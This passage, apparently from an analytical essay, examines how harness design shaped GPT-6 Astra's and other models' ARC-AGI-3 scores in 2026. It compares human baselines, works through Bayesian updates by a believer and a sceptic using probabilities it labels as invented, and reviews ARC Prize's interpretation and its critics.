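A more elaborate harness had an even larger effect. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, have the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this scored 95.35% on the public games. The figure is somewhat inflated, because when a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. They also supplied the strategy, so some of the credit for generalising belongs to them. But they didn't change the model's parameters, so the 13.3% was not the limit of what it could do.

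By September, ARC Prize was publishing two scores, one from its standard harness and one from a "provider adapter". The standard harness carries forward whatever notes the model selects. The adapter uses the model developer's own system to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long records, much as OpenAI had done in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results on the semi-private games, and Faisal's article gives the December results.

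| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December | 81.2% | Not given |

The adapter also made the test cheaper. Astra scored 99.9% with it for about $19,000 and 62.7% without it for $26,000. These are its best scores with each harness, and they come from different effort settings. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter and 54.8% without it, a gap of 45 points instead of 37.

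*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) disputes crediting the model for GPT-6.2 Astra's 99.9%. The harness does account for a large part of that score, but similar settings had got GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%. That result was on the public games, where Sol had scored higher than on the semi-private ones. Most of the roughly 60-point gap between Sol and Astra must therefore come from the model. Astra also scored far above Sol's 7.8% without the adapter, though ARC Prize may have improved its standard harness between the two tests. The harness matters more for the ranking, because Astra scores 99.9% with the adapter but is 11 points behind Claude on the standard test.

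### What 100% means for a person

ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimated from the official records of human play that the average tester scored 48%. Both can be true, because people have solved every game, but an individual may lose points by failing some levels or taking more moves than the baseline allows.

OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with the two settings was about 10 points below the average tester, whereas it was 62 points below the "human" baseline. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this comparison, but the size of the gap does depend on the baseline. ARC Prize's own report on Astra uses a more natural baseline, the median person who played each level. Astra needed fewer moves than that person on 96% of levels.

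### Three results, two readers

Suppose a believer and a sceptic each want to know whether a system is generally intelligent, meaning it can learn almost any new task about as well as a person can. For each new system, the believer starts with a 10% probability that it is, and the sceptic with 2%. All the probabilities in this table are invented.

| Result | Reader | Probability if general | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | New belief |
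|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 scores 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 | Believer | 0.9 | 0.15 | 6 | 40% |
| | Sceptic | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3% |
| A leading model scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 | Believer | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 5.5% |
| | Sceptic | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Believer | 0.95 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 51% |
| | Sceptic | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.7% |

In December 2024, the believer was impressed that o3 had solved private puzzles that language models had failed for years. The sceptic noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on the practice puzzles, and that a competition entry had already reached 53.5%. Then the released o3 got about 3% on ARC-AGI-2. If a generally intelligent system would do that badly 10% of the time and any other system 90% of the time, the believer's probability that o3 is generally intelligent falls from 40% to 7%, below where it started. The tiny solvers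 have since supported the sceptic's view that a system could do well on ARC-AGI-1 without being general.

The sceptic could still have missed important evidence for a different claim, that training models to reason would soon make them much better at many other tasks. If o3's score was twice as likely with that claim true as with it false, a reader who had given the claim a 20% probability should have raised it to 33%, and one who had given it 50% should have raised it to 67%. Language models won gold at the mathematics olympiad seven months later, and coding agents became widely useful. *ARC-AGI-3* says that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint when this kind of reasoning arrived. That account is generous to the foundation's own test, but Chollet did recognise the change immediately.

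The sceptic treated the failures of March 2026 as ten times stronger evidence against general intelligence than the believer did, which now looks like an overreaction. The sceptic had thought a generally intelligent model very unlikely to fail in the official harness, while the believer had thought it might well fail. OpenAI's experiment in July showed how much the harness could hold a model back. It didn't retest the models from March, though, and they may have been as limited as the sceptic believed.

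The sceptic would have done even worse to predict from this failure that models would keep failing. Suppose that in March the believer gave a 40% chance that a leading model would pass 90% within a year, and the sceptic gave 5%. Astra passed 90% in under six months, which favours the believer's forecast by 8 to 1. But if they had specified the standard harness, the question would still have been open in December, when the best score on that harness was 81.2%.

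Astra's success is the hardest of the three to judge. ARC Prize says that nobody can memorise the games because the test games are hidden. That rules out learning the solutions in advance, but not practising on similar games, which OpenAI had five months to do between the test's release and Astra's. If the sceptic learned that OpenAI had not done this, and so adopted the believer's likelihood ratio, the sceptic's belief would rise to 16% instead of 3.7%.

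Later results haven't supported the believer's 51%. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch AI's general index put Astra at 166, compared with 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. So a huge jump on ARC-AGI-3 came with a much more ordinary overall lead. If the games are all about equally hard for a model, a modest improvement can be enough to solve nearly all of them at once.

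In October, Astra also fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, and in November Hong found that its successor did too. If a generally intelligent system would fall short 20% of the time and any other system 95% of the time, the October result lowers the believer's probability that Astra is generally intelligent from 51% to 18%, and the sceptic's from 3.7% to 0.8%. The December competition gives the sceptic some further support. An entry by Tufa Labs, running offline, scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that a system built for these games can score this high without being able to do much else.

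### ARC Prize's reading and its critics

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It uses its tests to measure the "residual gap" between that ability and what current AI can do, and has never said that passing one of them would prove general intelligence. When systems close one gap, it looks for another. After the 2025 competition, ARC Prize (2025) welcomed systems that repeatedly refine their own answers but said that AGI still needed new ideas.

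Chollet and colleagues argued in January 2026 that reasoning models do well only where their training covers the subject and their answers can be checked. Machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation, they wrote, "remain firmly within the realm of science fiction".

Astra's result seems to conflict with that theory. ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to need almost no knowledge, and a player gets little feedback before finishing a level. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of them. Either Astra can adapt to new situations better than the theory allows, or it had practised on enough similar games to explain its result without contradicting the theory. ARC Prize can't tell which without knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

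*ARC-AGI-3* also defined beating the test in advance as matching human efficiency on games the system had never seen, averaged over all the private games. OpenAI said at Astra's launch that the model "saturates" the test. That is hard to dispute for the semi-private games with the adapter, but the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed.

Critics disagree about what the whole series has shown. The Decoder's article on ARC-AGI-2 attributed the test's rising scores to relentless optimisation, and the competition supports that reading. OpenAI instead complained that poor test conditions had made its model look much worse than it was, and the experiment with the two settings supports that too. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users were finding faults in the model even as it got a perfect score.

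If ARC Prize replaces each test once AI can pass it, there will nearly always be a current test that AI fails, however capable it becomes. So how long each test lasts is more informative than the first scores. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 well under two, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months if the adapter counts. These shorter times could mean that AI is getting better at adapting to new tasks, or that companies are putting more effort into a test they now consider important.

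According to Faisal, ARC Prize believes that, as of 2026, AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. It sees goal-setting, planning, memory and exploration at work in both the year's major mathematical proofs and ARC-AGI-3. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Leading models will probably score low at first, because ARC Prize is looking for tasks they can't do.
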